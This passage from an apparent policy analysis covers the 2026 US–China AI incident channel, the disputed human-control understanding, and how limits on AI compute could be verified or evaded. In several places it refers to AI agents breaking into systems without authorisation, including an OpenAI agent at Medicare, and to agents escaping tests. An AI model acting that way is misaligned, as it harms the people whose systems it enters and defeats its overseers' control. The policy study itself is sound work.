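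None of these experiments tests the kind of failure that occurred with the Chinese ship. A model that never recommends a nuclear strike can still misidentify a ship's cargo, and even a cautious person may act on its answer. Researchers could study this by giving officers intelligence reports with planted errors and counting how many they catch. They could also label the claims that came from a chatbot in some of the reports and test whether officers check those claims more carefully.

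## The US–China AI incident channel and the limits of verification

In September 2026, a few months after the Chinese ship incident, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for warning each other about accidents involving AI. In November their leaders reportedly agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. Neither agreement limits what either country may build. A limit would be much harder to negotiate, because each government would want proof that the other was complying, and the inspections that provide it can also expose secrets.

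### What the two governments agreed

Chinese and American officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, China used the talks partly to object to American restrictions on its AI industry. That November, Xi and Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement covers only that decision, not the software that warns of attacks or recommends targets.

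In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. The Americans proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security, according to Erica Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would next meet by November.

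Bessent gave more details of the plan on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. But The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him describing a narrower rule, that "no major military operation" should start without human involvement. The first version would require a person to take part whenever an air-defence system fired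 at an incoming missile, while the second would probably let the system fire on its own.

According to VOA, the agreement appears in no written statement from the summit. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control but did not mention military decisions. *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a written joint declaration at the same summit, reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The only public evidence for the AI understanding is Bessent's account, which he gave in two versions.

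The two governments also describe their broader cooperation differently.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which the White House says both sides agreed to use | "Artificial intelligence", in September and again in November |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same, and to prevent misuse jointly |
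| Human control | People take part in major military decisions, according to Bessent | AI always remains under human control |
| Rules for other countries | Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" | The United Nations should be the main channel |

Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports China's preference for the United Nations, from a foreign ministry briefing. The difference in names may also matter. An American official could argue that the channel does not cover an ordinary chatbot's mistakes because the chatbot is not a "super intelligence", while a Chinese official who had agreed to discuss "artificial intelligence" would expect to hear about them.

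It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed it for 27 November, and on 24 November the Chinese outlet Caixin still described it as due that month. In the commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, said the two sides could define serious risks and decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. A penalty for failing to report would go well beyond anything in the American announcement. The account also wanted more countries to have a voice.

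### How a warning channel could help

Lonergan considers these arrangements confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as hotlines or advance notice, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting forces. She does not count them as arms control because they have no enforcement or verification and would not slow AI development or change the balance of power.

The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, shows how such a measure can work. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the Liberty, an American intelligence ship in the Mediterranean. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American carrier aircraft were flying to help the ship. Soviet forces in the area could see the aircraft but did not know their orders, and without the message they might have thought the United States was joining the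 war.

An early message about a runaway AI agent could help in the same way, by telling the victim whose system had broken in and that nobody had ordered it to. Soviet observers could check Johnson's message against where the aircraft went. To check a message about a hacking accident, however, a government would need records from the company, and it might still suspect a deliberate attack.

A hotline is also useless if nobody answers. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Contacts have improved since then. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communication in Washington in early November 2026 and met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters. But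 their memorandum on preventing accidents was progressing slowly, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

The governments have not said publicly which incidents should trigger a warning, as Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Specialists quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects governments to report an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The OpenAI agent's break-in at Medicare would have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

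A low threshold gives the other side earlier warning but also produces more reports, most of them trivial. Under a high threshold, the victim might discover the intruder before receiving a report. It is unclear whether either threshold would cover the Chinese ship incident, in which a chatbot misled its own users and no system escaped.

### The missing incident data

The economist Lizzi Lee and the AI policy researcher Simon Hedlin argue in the Slovenian newspaper Delo that the US and Chinese governments both lack the information they have promised to share. Neither US federal law nor the White House accord requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The US government's main AI testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's institute, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British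 developers released one.

China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides the work among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the planning agency and others. According to Lee and Hedlin, some of these agencies lack technical skill, while many of the best-qualified specialists work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models. Chinese developers also know less about how the models they release for download are misused.

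Companies can also be slow to pass on what they know, as OpenAI was after the Medicare break-in. Triolo thinks both countries need domestic reporting rules first, and technical staff to handle the messages.

Even a timely warning can get lost inside the government that receives it. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia, but the notice never reached Russia's early-warning radar crews, who reported a possible missile attack. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the rocket fell into the sea. Warnings sent through an AI incident channel run by finance and trade officials would have to reach hospital administrators, power companies and military hackers, who would be the first to notice an intruder and might be the first to respond.

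### Why limits would be harder

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why states manage to limit some technologies and not others. The first factor is how easily an outsider can distinguish military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy, which determines how much else inspectors would see.

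Intercontinental missiles are recognisable, and satellites could count their silos without anyone entering them. Centrifuges are harder to verify because they have both civil and military uses, so inspectors need close access. But an enrichment plant is a separate site, and a visit reveals fairly little about the rest of the country. AI chips also have both uses, and inspecting them closely could reveal much more. The same rack could serve a bank and then be used to plan air strikes. Seeing the rack would not tell an inspector enough to judge compliance, but reading everything on it would also expose the bank's secrets and the air force's plans.

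Some forms of AI are easier to inspect than others. Training the largest models takes so many specialised chips that governments could try to regulate that hardware instead of AI in general. Inspectors could find the chips more easily, but they still wouldn't know what the finished model is for.

The negotiations over a nuclear test ban in 1963 show how hard verification can be even when the banned act is a nuclear explosion. As Daley (2026) explains in *Proving the Negative*, seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviet Union feared that the inspectors would spy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, rather than scientific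 calculations.

A simplified calculation gives some idea of how much the four extra inspections mattered. Suppose that the Soviet Union conducts 5 secret tests in a year, that seismographs cannot distinguish them from some number of earthquakes, and that inspectors pick at random which of these tremors to investigate. If inspectors always recognise a test site when they visit it, their chances of catching at least one test are as follows.

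| Unexplained tremors, including 5 tests | With 3 inspections | With 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 31% |
| 50 | 28% | 55% |
| 20 | 60% | 92% |

With 50 unexplained tremors, the extra inspections roughly double the chance of catching a violation. Better seismographs that cut the number of unexplained tremors to 20 would raise that chance slightly more, even with only three inspections. The seismographs would also reveal little about Soviet factories or bases.

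Better analysis carries more risk with AI. Daley argues that better software for analysing a data centre's records makes violations easier to detect but also reveals more about how the developer builds its models. If the developer responds by hiding more of its records, some doubt about compliance remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use it to demand more access.

The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which other countries could detect from outside, but allowed them underground. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all underground. An AI agreement that covered only what satellites can see might similarly push developers toward smaller sites and better algorithms.

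### What inspectors could detect

Proposals for verifying limits on AI focus mostly on computing power. Daley examines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size, and laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A joint secretariat would compare these records with lists of chips and ask to visit sites where the two did not match. The table shows what the main verification tools could contribute.

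| Tool | Could detect | Could miss | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Large numbers of chips missing from a declared stock | Smuggled chips, and what any chip is doing | Sellers keep sales records, but no international register exists |
| Data-centre inspection | Undeclared large sites, unexpected hardware or power use | Work spread across small sites, and the purpose of a model | Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience, but nobody has tried it for an AI treaty |
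| Hardware-enabled guarantees | Undeclared training on chips that have the feature | Older chips, and chips whose owner has defeated the protection | Companies sell some of the components, but none has withstood a determined state |

Chip counts become less useful as the number of chips grows. Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size above which California's frontier AI law of 2025 applies to a model. An Nvidia H100 can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. If *n* chips have gone missing and someone has connected them in one place, the run takes

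10²⁶ ÷ (*n* × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) days

because a day has 86,400 seconds. If inspectors cannot account for 1% of a million chips, the 10,000 missing ones would need 289 days to finish. If they cannot account for 1% of ten million chips, the missing 100,000 would need only 29. Counting errors that seem acceptable now could therefore hide a much faster project in a few years. The Institute for Progress estimate that smuggled Nvidia chips supply 22% of China's AI computing suggests that real errors could be far larger than 1%.

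Inspecting data centres would catch some projects that counting missed. Large sites and their power supplies are visible, and inspectors could check whether the hardware matches the declaration. They might also infer from power use and network traffic whether chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. But inspectors who learn where a site's cooling equipment and power lines are would also know how to disable it. MAIM's supporters want rivals to accept inspections as an alternative to sabotage, but a government might refuse inspections for fear of making sabotage easier.

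Hardware-enabled guarantees are meant to reduce this exposure. The chip would keep a cryptographically signed record of its use, so inspectors could check the size of a training run without seeing the data or the code. In a 2023 proposal by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would later show inspectors how the training had led from one fingerprint to the next, and the inspectors could check this by repeating small parts of the training.

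Some verification technology is already on sale. Recent Nvidia chips can prove to a distant customer that they are running approved software, a process called remote attestation. But companies developed it largely to protect customers from hackers and dishonest cloud providers, whereas a treaty would have to guard against a government that owns the chips and can take them apart in a laboratory. In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracts the secret attestation keys of some Intel processors using equipment that costs less than $1,000, far less than a state could spend.

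Mistrust is another obstacle. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that there were any. Beijing would be even less likely to trust an American chip designed to report on its owner, and Washington would have the same doubts about a Chinese one. The two countries could design the protective parts jointly and let each other's engineers examine them, but they would still have to deal with the millions of chips already in use.

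None of these tools measures what a model can do. A developer with a better algorithm could stay under the declared limit, and a thief who copied a finished model would not need a large training run. The tools would be most useful for warning of a very large project and least useful for enforcing a ban on a particular ability.

Warning may still be useful. Daley thinks it would be easier to agree on than a cap, because both countries could go on building, but only if the leader doesn't expect a small advantage to become permanent, which may not be the case. A leader that does expect this gains by hiding its progress and has no reason to accept monitoring. The Straits Times reports that Bessent called America's lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that believes this might disclose an accident but would be reluctant to announce its next training run.

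### Reassurance as an alternative

Rivals that cannot verify a limit can still try to convince each other that they are not seeking dominance. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favours combining restraint, assurance and resilience. Restraint means avoiding steps that a rival would see as a bid for dominance. Assurance means giving the rival reasons to believe in that restraint, a problem that the 2026 paper *Demonstrating Restraint* also addresses. Resilience means being able to absorb an attack or accident, so that a government has less reason to act early out of fear.

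The US and China have given each other many verbal assurances. Xinhua reports that Trump and Xi agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", where "strategic stability" has its broadest sense of orderly relations. The Korea Times reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said in Washington that the United States was not pursuing "the strangulation of China". But he also insisted on a favourable balance of power in Asia, and the Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

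Words are weak evidence of peaceful intent because a hostile government can say them just as easily. An act is better evidence if a hostile government would lose more by it than a peaceful one. Suppose that gaining a rival's trust is worth 50 in arbitrary units. By pausing training for six months, a government that only wants security might lose 10, and one that expects to win permanent dominance might lose 100. Only the first would choose to pause, so the rival could infer from a pause that the government only wants security. If both would lose 10, both would pause and the rival would learn nothing about their intentions.

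When Mikhail Gorbachev announced in December 1988 that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, NATO could watch the tanks leave. A pause in AI training is much harder to observe. A government could announce one and secretly keep training without losing anything, so the announcement alone would give its rival no reason to be reassured. Reassurance therefore needs some verification too, although it can start with acts that outsiders can easily see, such as delaying construction of a large data centre or letting foreign evaluators publish their tests of a new model.

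Resilience does not depend on a rival's honesty. A hospital that repairs its software and keeps its records offline is safer from Chinese hackers, American AI agents that have escaped a test, and criminals, and it does not need to know which of them will attack. Much of this work can also be done without alarming anyone, which was not true of missile defences during the Cold War. Protecting the data centres that train frontier models is more ambiguous, since a rival may see it as preparation for a race that nobody could stop.
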